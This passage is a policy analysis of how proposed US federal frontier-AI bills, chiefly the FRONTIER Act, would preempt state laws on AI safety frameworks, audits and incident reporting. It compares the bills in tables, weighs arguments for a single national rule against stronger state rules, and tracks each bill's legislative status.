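The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. The table compares four kinds of state rule, including one that no state has yet adopted.

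| State rule | H.R. 8094 | June draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of training data (A.B. 2013) | Stays | Displaced for three years | Probably stays | Stays if it counts as stronger protection |
| Frameworks and audits for frontier developers | Stay | Probably displaced for three years | Displaced, on the sponsors' reading | Stay if stronger than the federal rules |
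| Limits on how banks use AI to judge loans | Stay | Stay | Stay | Not a subject of the outline's announcement |
| A new duty to test frontier models after fine-tuning | Allowed | Probably barred for three years | Barred if the results must be disclosed or an outsider must run the test | Allowed if stronger than the federal rules |

The last row matters most for the modification criterion. None of the federal texts expressly requires a test after fine-tuning, and the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from making frontier developers publish one. Only Commerce could then require one.

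States would keep some powers under the FRONTIER Act. They could enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's attorney general could continue his unfair-competition case against OpenAI. They could also protect children from harmful chatbots and decide which AI systems their agencies buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' federal incident reports. They could also sue for penalties under the Act, unless the US Attorney General was already suing over the same violations.

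### Three problems with the clause

Under the FRONTIER Act, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. The Act doesn't define "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315 as the clause's targets, and the word "enforce" supports that view, since a state can enforce only a law it already has. But the LessWrong essay describes the clause as a bar on new state laws, and California could argue on the same basis that S.B. 53 isn't new because it predates the federal Act. Deleting "new" from the clause would settle whether it covers existing state laws.

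The second problem is that the clause has no delayed start, but many of the federal duties do. If a future Congress passed the same text and it became law on 1 July 2027, the state duties could end that day. Commerce would have until 28 December to set up its system for incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. For up to a year, a company might have no legal duty to follow a safety framework. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement begins.

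*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raises the related worry that courts might strike down the federal rules after Congress has displaced the state ones. A clause reviving the state laws if that happened would be a sensible precaution.

The third problem concerns models below the frontier threshold. The clauses on disclosure and audits refer to catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks from frontier models, so a state could probably still make the developer of a small virology model publish its safety tests. The incident clause refers more broadly to safety incidents involving any "AI model", so a state might be unable to make that developer report a dangerous incident, even though the federal Act wouldn't require a report.

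### One national rule or stronger state rules

Obernolte argues that a single set of rules would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the June draft would have turned leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards.

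The patchwork of state laws is still fairly small. A company that must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours. Compliance would cost more if states began to require different audits. If ten states each demanded their own audit at $2 million apiece (an invented figure), the $20 million total would be trivial for OpenAI but a quarter of revenue for a developer earning $80 million. This is a good argument for a common audit standard, but a weaker one for barring states from adding their own requirements.

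A better argument for the FRONTIER Act is that parts of it are stronger than the laws it would replace. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if no one is hurt. California did not treat the July attack on Hugging Face as reportable, but under the FRONTIER Act OpenAI would probably have had to report it to Commerce within 72 hours.

The Act's supporters include people who want strict regulation. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's audit rules and narrower preemption. The consumer group Public Knowledge called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to another release from her office.

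Opponents of preemption argue that states act faster than Congress. In a Roll Call story that ArcaMax reprinted, Brad Carson, who leads ARI, said that the June draft would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. He added that state legislators had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption. Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*.

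Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act, which came out later in July, narrows the preemption he objected to.

The value of state law depends partly on how quickly rules need to change. The July attack exposed a gap in S.B. 53, and California's legislature can still fix it. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would have to wait for Commerce or Congress to fix a similar gap in the federal rules. Experience so far favours the states, since three of them have passed frontier laws and Congress has passed none. A federal floor would keep the better federal rules and still let states fix gaps themselves, though companies would have some extra paperwork.

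### The November proposals and the Senate draft

The SAFE AI Act would set such a floor. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the bill, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office. Opposition to preemption extends beyond Democrats. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said that the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for her state to set its own safeguards.

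The announcement concerns frontier models and doesn't mention modified or open-weight models, so the bill probably wouldn't cover a smaller model that someone could easily modify to give weapons advice. The modification criterion in Beyer's other bill, H.R. 8094, could cover such a model, so the two bills would work better together.

Trahan released her summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on the same day, according to Targeted News Service. The July version covers open weights in its rule on substantial modifications and modified models in its emergency orders. Her revisions may have changed those provisions or the clauses on audits and state law.

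The Senate draft that Stan described in September included a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act also pair new federal duties with limits on the states. Their sponsors apparently believe that companies and enough Republicans will accept regulation only if it comes with preemption. The SAFE sponsors are testing whether a bipartisan bill can succeed without preemption.

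### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | In a House committee since 26 March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sent to House committees on 23 July 2026; revised summary in November |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Draft, September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November 2026; discussion draft in December |
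| MONITOR Act | Put forward in December 2026 |

The U.S. House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and science committees, and the bill was still pending in early September. That month, Rep. Lori Trahan and Beyer together urged House leaders to act immediately on AI, according to a release from Trahan's office. By November they were promoting separate bills with opposite approaches to state law.

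The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and has to start over in committee.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, according to News From The States' *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms* (2026), so Beyer, Jacobs and Trahan will be in the majority and should find it easier to get a hearing. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies. A disclosure bill like H.R. 8094 would be less demanding for companies than rival bills, but it would also benefit them less because it would not preempt state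 law.
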